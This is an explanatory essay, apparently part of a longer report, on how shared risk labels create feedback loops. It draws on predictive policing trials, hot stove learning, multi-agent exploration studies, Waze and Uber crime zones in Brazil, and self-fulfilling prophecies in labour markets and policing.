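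The patrols widened the gap between Black and white arrests for serious violent crime and for traffic incidents. For violent crime, this was mainly because police arrested fewer white people. For traffic incidents, weaker evidence suggests that they arrested more Black people. This is compatible with the Los Angeles result, because extra patrols may widen the gap whether an algorithm or an analyst chooses the location, and a trial that compares only those two would not detect this. The Markup obtained real PredPol predictions and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but this does not show that earlier patrols caused the skew.

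Other field trials measured crime rather than bias, with mixed results. Akpinar and colleagues summarise a randomised trial in Pittsburgh, where serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so arrests could hardly have driven a feedback loop. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell. Its model used past crimes, juvenile arrests and the homes of people on probation or parole, and earlier policing shapes the last two. In Kent, according to the Eticas Foundation, street violence fell by 6% after a four-month trial of PredPol, a change too small to attribute to the software without a comparison area.

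### Chicago's list of people

Chicago police attached the label to people instead of places. Their "heat list" named about 400 people whom an analysis of arrests and locations had linked to future violence. Lum and Isaac describe the case of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man. In late 2013 a police commander came to his home to warn him not to commit any more crimes, although he had no violent record and no recent contact with the police.

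The US National Institute of Justice funded the Chicago and Shreveport pilots and had the research organisation RAND evaluate them (R Street Institute, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*). *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the Chicago list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

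One explanation Saunders and colleagues offer is that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. If so, the list helped to produce arrests, and arrests were among the data used to build it. Being listed could then make an innocent person look more dangerous, or make a guilty person look more dangerous than an equally guilty neighbour who was not listed. But the comparison was not randomised, so listed people may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

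### How often the forecasts come true

A hit rate is the share of flagged places in which a crime of the predicted kind then happens. The Los Angeles trial gives only a relative figure. The algorithm's boxes contained about twice as many reported crimes as the analysts' boxes in North Hollywood and Southwest, and 3.2 times as many in Foothill. More complicated software does not always predict crime better. In Pittsburgh, a simple moving average of past crimes captured more crime on average than other models, including the type PredPol uses.

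Jabri's results allow only a rough guess at an absolute hit rate. The patrols prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 flagged squares. If that was 30% of the serious crimes that would otherwise have happened, there would have been about ten per 1,000 squares without patrols, so roughly 99 out of 100 flagged squares would have had none on a given shift. Serious crime is rare in any one small square, so a forecast can do much better than chance and still have a hit rate this low. A flag therefore doesn't justify an officer treating everyone in the square as a suspect.

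Hit rates are also a poor test for a loop, because patrols affect whether a forecast looks correct. They can make a correct forecast look wrong by deterring the crime, or make a forecast look right by discovering minor offences. A system's measured accuracy could therefore improve even while it was caught in a loop. The Baltimore study avoided this problem by measuring the share of all crimes that officers detected, which is possible only in a simulation, where researchers have a full list of crimes.

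### When a loop appears, how fast it grows and in which direction

All three simulations that let patrols add incidents to the record (Oakland, the random grid and Baltimore) showed signs of a feedback loop. The effect was weak or absent when patrols added little compared with what the police would have recorded anyway. In Baltimore it was also uneven, because changes in real crime sometimes drew officers away from where they had gathered.

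No field study has yet followed a feedback loop as it grew. Jabri comes closest by measuring the first step, the change in recorded crime after a patrol. Serious crime fell and traffic incidents probably rose, which suggests that loops are most likely where officers find the offences themselves. A robot fleet that logs only what its own robots encounter is more like those cases than like a burglary forecast, although none of these studies involved robots.

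The simulations are a poor guide to how fast real loops grow, because the speed depends on how quickly records accumulate. In one of Chapman and colleagues' settings, 1,600 squares had 16,000 crimes a day between them, so each averaged about 100 crimes in ten days. A flagged square with about ten serious crimes per 1,000 shifts, as assumed above, would take about 10,000 shifts to reach 100, or some nine years at three shifts a day. A loop based on traffic stops or drug possession could grow much faster, since officers can find those offences on almost any patrol.

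The direction of the bias depended on the data, as none of the models contained a rule that favoured or disfavoured a racial group. Oakland's drug records led patrols to Black and low-income areas, Bogotá's crime reports pointed to districts where victims were more willing to call the police, and on the random grid, chance determined which squares were singled out. In Baltimore, the same software drifted towards Black neighbourhoods with one set of crimes and mostly towards White ones with another, so a city cannot predict the direction of the bias from the software alone or from a study of another city.

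## Why avoiding a labelled place keeps a wrong label alive

Police patrols usually go to places labelled risky, but delivery robots and taxi drivers usually avoid them. Avoiding a place adds no new incidents to its record, so it doesn't add false support for the label as patrols can. But it adds no uneventful visits either, so a label that was wrong from the first day can stay wrong for years.

Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that learners who repeat what went well and drop what went badly become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options. A person or company that learns this way can look timid without disliking risk.

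When robots wrongly believe that a safe street is dangerous, they stop going there, so they collect no new evidence that could correct the mistake. If they instead believe that a dangerous street is safe, they keep using it and soon find out. With an accident on one visit in five, the chance of 20 visits without any accident is only about 1%. False alarms therefore last longer than false reassurance, although correcting false reassurance this way involves harmful accidents.

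Denrell and March found that learners suffer less from the effect if they learn slowly, imprecisely or with an unreliable memory, because they are more likely to return to an option they had dropped. But they also stay longer with options that really are bad. A fleet that erased its warnings every week would return both to the safe streets it had wrongly avoided and to the streets where its robots had been damaged.

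### Fewer visits are enough to bias an estimate

The effect appears even if a fleet keeps visiting a street but does so less often after a bad start. Denrell (2024) proved this in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In his example, a learner tries an option twice. The results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two results average above zero, the learner tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. Its estimate is the average of all the results. Over many learners, the mean estimate is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative estimate.

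The bias arises because later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. A first average of +1 makes up two results out of 12, so the final estimate will be 1/6 on average. A first average of −1 makes up two results out of three, and the final estimate stays at −2/3 on average. If the learner makes k tries at first, then h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, and the results have standard deviation σ, the average error is

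−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h))

The error is zero if h and l are equal, and it grows when results are more variable.

The same thing happens with incident rates. Suppose one visit in 20 to a street ends in an incident. A fleet makes 20 visits, then 100 more if all 20 were uneventful but only 10 more if any had an incident. Its estimate will average 5.9% instead of 5%, even though it kept visiting and counted every visit correctly. A fleet that visited more often after a bad start would slightly underestimate the danger, as long as it also counted its uneventful visits.

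Better statistics solve only part of the problem. Denrell shows that learners who follow Bayes' rule, and so give little weight to small samples, are right on average. But in his model more than half of them end up with a belief below the average value of the options, while a minority end up above it by a larger margin. The bias disappears with enough further visits, so a complete ban does more lasting damage than a reduced schedule.

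Online reviews are a shared record with this problem. Customers avoid poorly rated products and review only what they buy, so, as Denrell notes, a bad early rating tends to last longer than a good one.

### One incident and a hundred robots

Sharing can make the hot stove effect much stronger, depending on what the robots share. Suppose the company would accept incidents on up to 8% of visits. The street where 5% of visits end in an incident, such as a stolen parcel or a jammed wheel, should then stay open, but the robots follow a crude rule that closes it for good after one incident.

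If each of 100 robots keeps its own label and stops visiting after its first incident, a 5% chance of an incident per trip gives each robot a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of completing 20 trips without one. About 36 robots will therefore still be visiting after 20 trips, so the residents still get their deliveries even though the other 64 robots have wrongly labelled the place as risky.

If the robots share one label, the street stays open only until one of them has an incident there. After each robot has made one trip, the chance that none has had an incident is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so there is a 99.4% chance that the street is closed to the whole fleet. On average the first incident comes on the twentieth trip, and most of the robots that then stay away have never been there.

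The robots could instead pool the outcomes of those 100 trips before deciding. They would see five incidents on average, and the standard error of the estimated rate would be √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100), or about two percentage points. The estimate would fall between 3% and 7% about three times in four and would wrongly exceed the 8% limit only about 6% of the time.

| What the robots share | Average trips before the decision | Average incidents on those trips | Outcome |
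|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (up to 20 trips each) | 1,283 for the whole fleet | 64 | About 36 robots still visit |
| A verdict after the first incident | 20 | 1 | No robot visits |
| The outcomes of 100 trips | 100 | 5 | All robots still visit, with a probability of 94% |

The shared verdict leads to one incident instead of 64. It is also the better rule for a street that really is dangerous. If one visit in five ended in an incident, the fleet would leave after one incident, which would take five trips on average, whereas waiting for 100 outcomes would lead to about 20 incidents. Whether the extra information is worth the extra incidents depends on how serious they are, since an incident could be anything from a jammed wheel to a shooting.

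Adding a visit count to the shared verdict helps less than expected, because the fleet stops visiting a street right after an incident, so the record always ends with one. If the fleet closed many streets like this one and estimated each street's rate as one incident divided by the number of visits, the estimates would average about 16%, three times the true rate.

### Sharing conclusions compared with sharing experience

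A study of organisations found a similar difference in a less extreme setting. *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do* (Park and Puranam, 2020) simulated pairs of managers who repeatedly choose what type of candidate to hire. The main example has 50 types, and neither manager knows at the start which is best. In one version, each manager sees who the other hired and how well it went. In another, they average their opinions of all 50 types after every round.

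At first, pairs of managers who shared opinions or observed each other's results did better than managers who learned alone. Later, the pairs that shared opinions fell behind the managers who learned alone, while the pairs that observed results stayed ahead. Pairs that did both performed much like those that shared only opinions. After averaging their opinions, the managers soon made the same choices, so neither tried a type that both had undervalued.

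Larger samples explain little of the long-run benefit of learning from a partner. When Park and Puranam gave every manager the results for all 50 types, including those nobody had hired, that benefit faded within a few rounds. It came mostly from seeing the results of choices a manager would not have made, and a shared ban on a street removes those results.

Sharing opinions worked better when there were many options with similar payoffs and little time to try them, because quick agreement saved fruitless searching. A fleet that needs a passable route through a flooded city this afternoon may benefit from sharing opinions, while one that will serve the same few streets for years has more to gain from sharing observations. These managers shared graded opinions, and some still changed their minds, so robots that share a yes-or-no ban would probably get stuck faster.

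But pooling every observation does not guarantee that a fleet will find its mistakes. If the fleet above made its decision after 20 trips instead of 100, two incidents would put its estimate at 10%, over the limit. There is a 26% chance of two or more incidents, and no robot would go back after them. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result. Its agents arrive one at a time, see every earlier choice and its outcome, and choose between two options. If each agent picks the option with the better record, there is a real chance that nearly all of them will settle on the worse one, even if they start with many observations of both.

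In the model, a pessimistic fleet, which assumes a street is worse than its average record suggests, does not avoid this failure. Optimistic agents, which give an option the benefit of the doubt until the evidence against it is strong, help much more. Even a small share of them can greatly reduce the whole group's losses.

A robot that will pass Mill Street again tomorrow has some reason to find out whether it is safe, but such self-interest may not lead a group of agents to explore enough. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies agents that each make several decisions in a row. These agents had a reason to experiment, but the group could still abandon the better option for good, and its expected losses kept growing in proportion to time. Each new agent inherits the same discouraging record as the one before, and stays too briefly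 to have enough reason to test it.

These are worst cases in one respect, because every agent has the same two options and the same needs. Earlier work that Banihashem and colleagues discuss found that agents without any plan to explore can learn well if their circumstances differ enough and the options are related in a simple way. In a real fleet, only some robots will have a customer on the labelled street. If the software lets those robots through, their trips can supply the missing evidence.

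Copying can even help if it is weak enough. Toyokawa, Gaissmaier and Liljeholm (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, studied groups whose members could see each other's choices but not their earnings. In the basic model, a safe option always paid 1 and a risky one paid 1.5 on average. Learners on their own often had a bad early result and switched to the safe option. With moderate copying, the few who still chose the risky option drew others back to it, so the group collected more evidence and did better. Experiments with 585 people followed the predicted pattern. In the model, however, very strong copying of the majority could make groups do worse.

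In the street example, the 36 robots that keep visiting could play the part of this minority. A shared ban leaves no such minority.

### Language-model agents that settle too early

An early failure can make a language-model agent avoid relying on another agent, just as it can make a robot avoid a street. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested this. An agent had to give simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers, A or B. A was right 60% of the time and B 50%, but the agent did not know this. Before each choice, it saw how many times it had asked each peer and how many answers were correct. It was also told that a peer with few attempts might deserve more.

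The researchers ran the 50-question test 30 times for GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. All three tended to pick one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, so peer A usually got either nearly all the questions or hardly any. In many runs, the agent settled on the worse peer. GPT-5 experimented somewhat more but still often committed early.

For comparison, Choi and colleagues used a standard exploration algorithm called Upper Confidence Bound, or UCB. It gives each peer a score and picks the higher one:

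success rate so far + √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of questions the peer has received. The second term is a bonus for peers that have received few questions. Suppose peer A has answered 12 of 20 questions correctly and peer B has answered both of its questions incorrectly. Peer A scores about 1.0 and peer B about 1.2, so the algorithm tries peer B again. As evidence accumulates, the bonus shrinks and the success rate matters more. In the experiment, UCB usually gave most questions to the better peer while still trying the other.

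A gap of ten percentage points is hard to detect in 50 rounds, so even a sensible agent will sometimes favour the wrong peer. More worryingly, Qwen often gave nearly all its questions to a peer that was right 10% of the time instead of one that was right 50% of the time.

A further test of Qwen alone, with peers at 60% and 40%, helps locate the problem. Choi and colleagues counted a run as locked in if the agent chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

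| How the agent chose | Runs locked in on the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 50.0% |
| Instructions that included the UCB formula | 23.3% |
| UCB scores from an external calculator | 0.0% |
| UCB without a language model | 0.0% |

By the end, Qwen's choices under ordinary instructions were therefore no better than a coin toss. It could follow the scores when a calculator supplied them, but could not reliably calculate them itself. This suggests that, at least with small models, designers should build exploration into the software around the model instead of asking for it in the instructions.

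In the two-peer test the agent learned only from its own experience, so sharing did not cause its early commitment. The paper doesn't test what would happen if the agent wrote "peer B is unreliable" into a memory that other agents read. The street example suggests those agents would stop asking peer B before they had any experience of their own with it. Similar gaps in experience can produce stereotypes when the label concerns a group of people.

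### Crime zones in Waze and Uber

Navigation and ride-hailing apps in Brazil show how avoidance can harm residents and why a company might insist on it. In October 2015 the navigation app Waze directed Regina Múrmura, who was 70, and her husband into Caramujo, a favela near Rio de Janeiro. Favelas are informal settlements, mostly poor, and armed gangs control some of them. Gunmen fired at the car and killed her. CBS News' *Waze Navigation App Considers Controversial New Feature After Brazil Murder* reported that she had entered an incorrect address.

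Waze introduced crime alerts in 25 areas of Rio in August 2016, just before the Olympics. The company had been considering them for two years before Múrmura's death and said the shooting did not prompt its decision. According to MacSurfer's *Crime Alerts Come to Brazilian Waze, Just in Time for the Olympics*, Waze started from calls to Disque Denúncia, an anonymous crime hotline, and added data from universities and researchers. It then dropped the places where its users often drove, because it inferred that drivers were comfortable with the risk there. Volunteer map editors helped check the result. The remaining areas ranged from a single block to a whole neighbourhood.

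Waze got evidence from the hotline that did not depend on its own drivers. If violence in an area fell, the calls could fall too, even if no Waze user went there. In this respect the zones were less prone to lock-in than a robot fleet's map. But people call a hotline to report crimes, not uneventful trips. Nick Barnes, a political scientist who worked with the data, also said the calls mostly reflected crime in favelas, where residents may be afraid to go on record with the police.

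Dropping the busy areas made the test circular. Waze did not label an area if many of its users drove there, but a label gave users a reason to avoid the area. If Waze applied the same filter again, a labelled area would be less likely to have enough drivers to lose its label. MacSurfer also raised the opposite risk, that a popular area could be dangerous and still have no alert.

Waze tried to limit the harm. Someone who set a labelled area as home would get the alert only once, and the alert mentioned a higher chance of crime but didn't call the place a favela. The company also kept the list of areas secret. Quartz's *Waze can now warn you about high-crime neighborhoods in cities* described a report by a publication in Rocinha, Rio's largest favela, that Rocinha was on the list. Waze denied this and suggested that a driver had seen an alert nearby. Residents had no simple way to check without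 a public list.

Waze's handling of labelled areas has also varied. In Stanford eCorner's *Navigating Safety Solutions* (2017), Waze's Di-Ann Eisnor said that the app would warn drivers but still take them there, because they might be going home. She also said it was hard to keep the zones fair and up to date when gangs moved within months. According to an undated Waze help page, the app avoids high-risk areas by default. This default keeps through traffic out without anyone deciding that a particular trip is too dangerous, whereas a warning lets the driver decide.

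Uber went further and refused trips. Salon's *Big Brother Uber is controlling when and where Brazilians are allowed*, an opinion article that relies on reporting by the Brazilian outlet Nexo Jornal, says that Uber pulled out of many Rio favelas in 2014 and did not serve São Paulo's two largest favelas until about 2019. An undisclosed machine-learning process set the "zones of risk" using public security data and the characteristics of individual riders. Residents who requested a car learned that Uber was unavailable, and some riders heading home had to get out at the edge of the zone, miles away. In some cities up to 24% of the population lives in favelas, including the people furthest from public transport.

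During such a ban, Uber collects no trip data of its own that could show whether the area has become safer. Its Brazilian competitor 99 combined statistics with the judgement of security specialists and let drivers decide whether to work in its risk zones, since some of them lived there. Those drivers could keep adding evidence that might correct a label after others had left. The article gives no figures on whether they came to more harm, so it does not show that 99's policy was safer.

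### When the label protects lives

The dangers behind these policies are real. In December 2024 an Argentine tourist was driving his family back from Rio's Christ the Redeemer statue when his navigation app led them into a favela. Gunmen shot him twice, and he later died in hospital. Two weeks later a woman from São Paulo died of a gunshot wound after her Uber driver took a wrong turn. Daily Sabah's *Wrong turns lead into Rio de Janeiro's deadly gang-run favelas* cites the monitoring group Fogo Cruzado, which counted 19 people, including police officers, shot after entering favelas by accident in 2024. Five of them died. The count was the highest since the group began tracking such cases in 2016.

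Drivers also face risks on ordinary trips. In October 2026, app driver Luiz Fernando Santos was in very serious condition after someone shot him in the head in the Jacarepaguá district. According to *Motorista de app teria sido confundido com miliciano* (Freire, 2026), the attacker had apparently mistaken him for a militia member.

When the harm is this severe, the case for waiting for good evidence is much weaker. Collecting 100 outcomes on a street where 5% of trips ended in a shooting would mean about five shootings. A company can reasonably accept many false alarms to prevent even one shooting, as long as it counts what residents lose and looks for evidence that doesn't require sending strangers in.

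The danger also depends on who is driving and how. A longtime resident of Cidade Alta, a favela where gunfire injured five accidental visitors in 2024, told the news agency AFP that locals know to drive in at below 20 kilometres an hour, with the windows open, the headlights on and a hazard light flashing. Residents' trips would therefore show little about the risk to tourists, and vice versa. Pooled observations can also mislead if the store does not record who made each trip.

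More specific labels could protect strangers with less harm to residents. Uber has told AFP that it may block requests from some areas at certain times and on certain days, which is narrower than a ban lasting years. Waze has also worked with Onde Tem Tiroteio, a service that collects residents' reports of shootings. Waze's *Rio de Janeiro, Brasil* describes how the app passes these reports to drivers in real time. An observation of gunfire on a particular street this evening gives a driver a reason to turn round without marking the whole neighbourhood as still dangerous next month.

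Nobody has good figures on how many lives the warnings have saved. The record number of shootings in 2024 came eight years after Waze introduced its alerts, but Rio's security secretary said that fighting between armed groups had also become very intense that year. A driver who heeds an alert and turns round does not appear in Fogo Cruzado's count, whether or not anyone would have fired. A company could send robots on planned test visits to find out, but it cannot ask people to make such visits where a mistake may kill them.

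## When the treatment of labelled people makes the label true

In the urn model of police patrols, North's record filled up with incidents although its residents behaved no differently from South's. But a label can change how people behave. If the robots' locked lids and cameras annoy residents of Mill Street so much that they start kicking the robots, the street really becomes more dangerous. A complete count of incidents and visits would expose a label that only looks confirmed, because the true rate has stayed the same, but not one that has become accurate because of how people respond to it.

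Merton (1948) named this process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. A self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a false belief and leads to behaviour that makes it true. In Merton's invented example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, and depositors rush to withdraw their money, which ruins the bank. Anyone who believed the rumour can then cite the ruin as proof.

Merton's main real-world example was American trade unions that shut out Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, exclusion from the unions and from many jobs left thousands of them out of work, and employers facing strikes offered them jobs. Merton argued that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted them. Other things also changed in those decades, so this is not a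 controlled test. It is still the right kind of test because it shows what happened when the treatment changed, while a more careful count of strikebreakers would only have confirmed the unions' belief.

Labelling theory applies a similar idea to crime. According to the summary in *Police stops to reduce crime* (Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues, 2023), a person whom the authorities treat as a criminal may come to see himself as one, spend more time with people who break the law, and turn against conventional society. He can also lose a job or his place in school because of the label, and then he has less to lose by breaking the law.

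### A prediction that fits the data it causes

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues put the problem in mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction is stable if it is the best possible prediction for the data it causes, so retraining on that data gives the same prediction.

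Suppose the incident rate on Mill Street is 5% when robots treat people normally, and wary treatment adds half of whatever risk the fleet believes in. If b is the believed risk, the actual rate is

r = 5% + b/2

A label of 40% leads to a rate of 25%. When the fleet corrects its label to 25%, the rate falls to 17.5%. Each correction halves the remaining distance to 10%, where the label and the rate agree. That 10% is twice what the rate would have been without any label, even though the fleet corrected its label to match each new rate.

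This would happen even without the original mistake. A fleet that started with a label of 5%, the correct rate under normal treatment, would record 7.5%, then 8.75%, and also end at 10%. Resetting the label would therefore achieve little if the robots kept treating people according to the believed risk.

The outcome depends on how strongly people respond.

| Actual incident rate | Rates after a label of 40%, with an update each time | Long-run rate |
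|---|---|---|
| 5% plus half the believed risk | 25%, 17.5%, 13.8% | 10% |
| 5% plus nine tenths of the believed risk | 41%, 41.9%, 42.7% | 50% |
| 5% plus all of the believed risk | 45%, 50%, 55% | 100% |
| 30% minus half the believed risk | 10%, 25%, 17.5% | 20% |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, when a system minimises squared error, retraining converges to a single stable prediction if a one-point change in believed risk changes the actual rate by less than one point. In the third row, the response is exactly one for one, and the believed risk keeps rising until every visit ends in an incident. The last row describes deterrence, where a higher believed risk leads to precautions that lower the incident rate. The estimates then swing above and below the stable value before settling, or never settle if the response is abrupt enough. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an outcome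 always happens when its predicted probability is below 50% and never happens otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 100% forever.

People may also tolerate mild suspicion and react only when it becomes obvious. Suppose the rate is 5% as long as the believed risk is below 20%, and 30% once the belief reaches that level. A fleet that starts with a label of 40% will find a rate of 30% and stay there, while one that starts with 10% will settle at 5%. Both fleets end up with accurate maps, but the street's rate depends entirely on the starting label.

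Sharing labels increases the fleet's influence over the people it makes predictions about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) discusses performative power, a measure of how much a platform can steer people through its predictions. Suppose that residents of Mill Street respond to the average treatment they get from 100 robots. If one robot wrongly estimates the risk at 40% and the other 99 treat people normally, the actual rate rises from 5% to only 5.2%, and the robot can soon detect its error. If all 100 use the same 40% label, the rate rises to 25%, and the error looks like an exaggeration of a real danger.

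### Two correct beliefs about identical people

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed that two groups with the same abilities can end up with different reputations that are both correct. In their model, workers decide whether to acquire a skill, at a cost that varies from person to person. Employers see only each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test of the skill, and they set a stricter standard for promotion if they believe that few members of the group are qualified.

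This example uses invented numbers but follows Coate and Loury's logic. A trained worker gets a clear pass 20% of the time and an unclear result 80% of the time. An untrained worker gets a clear fail 60% of the time and an unclear result 40% of the time. Promotion is worth $10,000 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly across workers from $0 to $10,000. An employer loses as much by promoting an untrained worker as it gains by promoting a trained one, so promoting people with unclear results pays if at least a third of the group is trained.

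If employers believe that 60% of a group is trained, they promote everyone except the clear fails. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 40% to 100%. That increase is worth $6,000, so 60% of the group trains. If employers believe that only 20% of the group is trained, they promote only the clear passes. Training then raises the chance from zero to 20%, which is worth $2,000, so 20% of the group trains. Employers can therefore hold the first belief about one group and the second about an identical group, and be right about both.

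A single fair-minded employer could not change this. If one employer in 100 relaxed its standard, training would be worth about $2,040 instead of $2,000, and hardly any more people would train. The employer would lose money on the extra promotions, which would seem to confirm that the other employers were right.

Forcing all employers to change may not be enough either. Coate and Loury studied a rule that requires equal promotion rates for both groups, and found that it removes the stereotype in some circumstances but can preserve or even worsen it in others. In the example, suppose the trusted group makes up four fifths of the workforce. Employers could comply by promoting everyone in the distrusted group who did better than a clear fail, plus a third of those who clearly failed. Members of that group would then have less reason to train, and the trained share could get stuck at 40%.

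Laboratory experiments give more support to the worry that discrimination returns than to the worry about low standards. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the good outcome, but their participants invested more in skills than the theory predicts for the bad outcome. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) found that subsidies for hiring the disfavoured workers almost ended discrimination, but few of the gains remained after the subsidies stopped.

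### Cashiers and biased managers

A study of a French supermarket chain provides unusually good evidence that treatment affects performance. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) followed 204 new cashiers in 34 stores over 4,371 working days. A computer program set their shifts, so they could not choose their managers, and each worked under different managers on different days. The researchers classed 28% of the cashiers as minority workers because of their North African or Sub-Saharan African names.

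Managers took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone sorts words into pairs of categories. Managers who sorted faster when North African names shared a category with words such as "incompetent" got higher bias scores. Biased managers might also be worse at their jobs, so Glover and colleagues compared the change in minority cashiers' performance with the change in other cashiers' performance under the same managers.

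For each extra standard deviation of manager bias, minority cashiers were absent about one percentage point more often, against an average absence rate of 1.6%. They also scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, out of about 18.5, and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. Manager bias lowered their pay by an estimated 2.5% because they spent less time at work.

The most likely explanation for the effect is that biased managers paid minority workers less attention. In a later survey, minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember a biased manager, and cashiers of every background had scanned faster under managers they remembered. Open hostility does not seem to explain the effect, since minority cashiers did not say that biased managers disliked them and reported that these managers gave them less cleaning to do. A robot that merely keeps its distance from labelled people could have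 a similar effect.

The prophecy was only partly fulfilled. Even under biased managers, minority cashiers served about as many customers as their colleagues. Under unbiased managers they served 9% more, although this figure comes from only about 300 working days. Glover and colleagues suggest that the company may have set a higher hiring standard for minority applicants because it expected them to perform worse, and that bias then reduced these stronger workers' performance to the average. The company's overall records would show two equally productive groups and reveal neither problem.

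The evidence on bias also has gaps. Managers took the test about 17 months after the period studied, and Glover and colleagues can't fully rule out that earlier bad experiences with minority workers had shaped the managers' scores.

### Police stops and later delinquency

In studies of police stops, it is hard to separate a change in behaviour from a change in what officers notice. For *The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops*, Del Toro, Lloyd and colleagues (2019) used boys' reports of their own conduct instead of police records. They surveyed 645 boys, mostly Black or Latino, at six high schools in heavily policed neighbourhoods of a large city in the southern United States. The boys answered questions about stops, distress and delinquent acts such as theft up to four times over two school years.

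About 40% of the boys studied by Del Toro and colleagues reported at least one police stop. After adjustment for earlier delinquency, boys who reported more stops also reported more delinquency 6, 12 and 18 months later. The researchers estimated that each stop was followed by an increase of 0.10 standard deviations after six months, a small effect that could add up for the 78 boys with five or more stops. The link was stronger for younger boys, and psychological distress explained part of it.

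Earlier delinquency did not significantly predict later stops, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that police merely stopped boys who were already in trouble. But the link only narrowly missed statistical significance in the study's simpler model, which left out distress and most other factors, so that explanation remains possible. The stops were not randomly assigned, and officers may have reacted to things the survey missed, such as a boy's friends. Only 158 boys took part in all four rounds, and those who left after the first had reported more stops and more delinquency.

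Petersen and colleagues reviewed 40 studies, mostly American, and found that people who had been stopped by police reported about 15% more delinquency than people who had not, and had 46% higher odds of a mental health problem. Many of the studies could not establish whether the stops came before these problems.

### When attention lowers the rate

The same review found that crime was 13% lower in areas where police used stops than in comparison areas. Crime was also 7% lower in nearby areas, so offenders did not seem to have just moved there. Only one of the 40 studies was a randomised trial, but the lower crime is consistent with Jabri's finding that patrols reduced serious crime in the squares PredPol flagged.

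Police stops can reduce crime in an area while making the people stopped more likely to offend. Suppose 1,000 residents commit 100 offences a year. Police stop 100 of these residents, who had committed ten of the offences. If the stopped residents then commit 15% more, their total rises to 11.5. If the other 900 become more cautious because they see police about, and their total falls from 90 to 75.5, the area has 87 offences, or 13% fewer. A label on the area would then look exaggerated, while labels on the people stopped would look increasingly justified. The balance between deterrence and increased offending may also differ between groups, and the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt based an argument against profiling on that possibility.

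Police may be able to avoid this trade-off, since they can focus on a place without suspecting everyone in it. Petersen and colleagues conclude that hot spots policing and efforts to solve specific local problems generally reduce crime more than stops do, often without the same harm to individuals. They also conclude that the evidence for these approaches is stronger.

### Whether an accurate label needs correction

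For some decisions, an accurate label is good enough. A company deciding whether to send a fragile parcel down Mill Street tonight needs to know the incident rate under its robots' current behaviour. If that rate is 10% and the map shows 5%, more parcels will break than the company expects, whoever is to blame for the difference.

But the company also has to decide how its robots should behave, and for that decision 10% is misleading. The company could conclude that the street is dangerous and that the locked lids and cameras are a sensible response, when normal treatment would cut the rate to 5%. Deterrence leads to the opposite mistake. In the last row of the table, a label of 20% is accurate, but a company that dropped its precautions because 20% seemed tolerable would soon face a rate of 30%.

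Checking predictions against outcomes will not reveal either problem. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a system can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, no matter how the predictions affect those outcomes. Such predictions can pass demanding accuracy tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Someone who looked only at the data might conclude that the predictions had no influence.

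A stable prediction may not have the smallest error. With a label of 10% and a rate of 10%, the average squared error on Mill Street is 0.09. If the fleet acted as though the risk were zero, the rate would be 5% and the error only 0.05. The prediction would be slightly too low, but half as many incidents would occur. Ordinary retraining would not stay there, because the fleet would see the 5% rate and start treating people warily again. More frequent updates don't solve this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of systems that learn continuously also end up at stable predictions.

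The company can keep an honest estimate of the risk and still tell its robots to treat people normally. To find out whether that would help, it needs a record of how the robots behaved on each visit and what happened, with some variation in the behaviour. Glover and colleagues could detect the effect of bias because the same cashiers worked under different managers. If every manager had read the same label and acted on it in the same way, there would have been no better days to compare with the worse ones.

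## How repetition between agents passes for independent evidence

In the examples so far, the shared store counted each incident once. But agents also copy, summarise and relay each other's labels, so one incident can enter the record several times. Double counting means treating these copies as separate observations. It makes a fleet more confident without giving it new information, so its confidence in a street's risk label can rise even if no other robot goes near the street.

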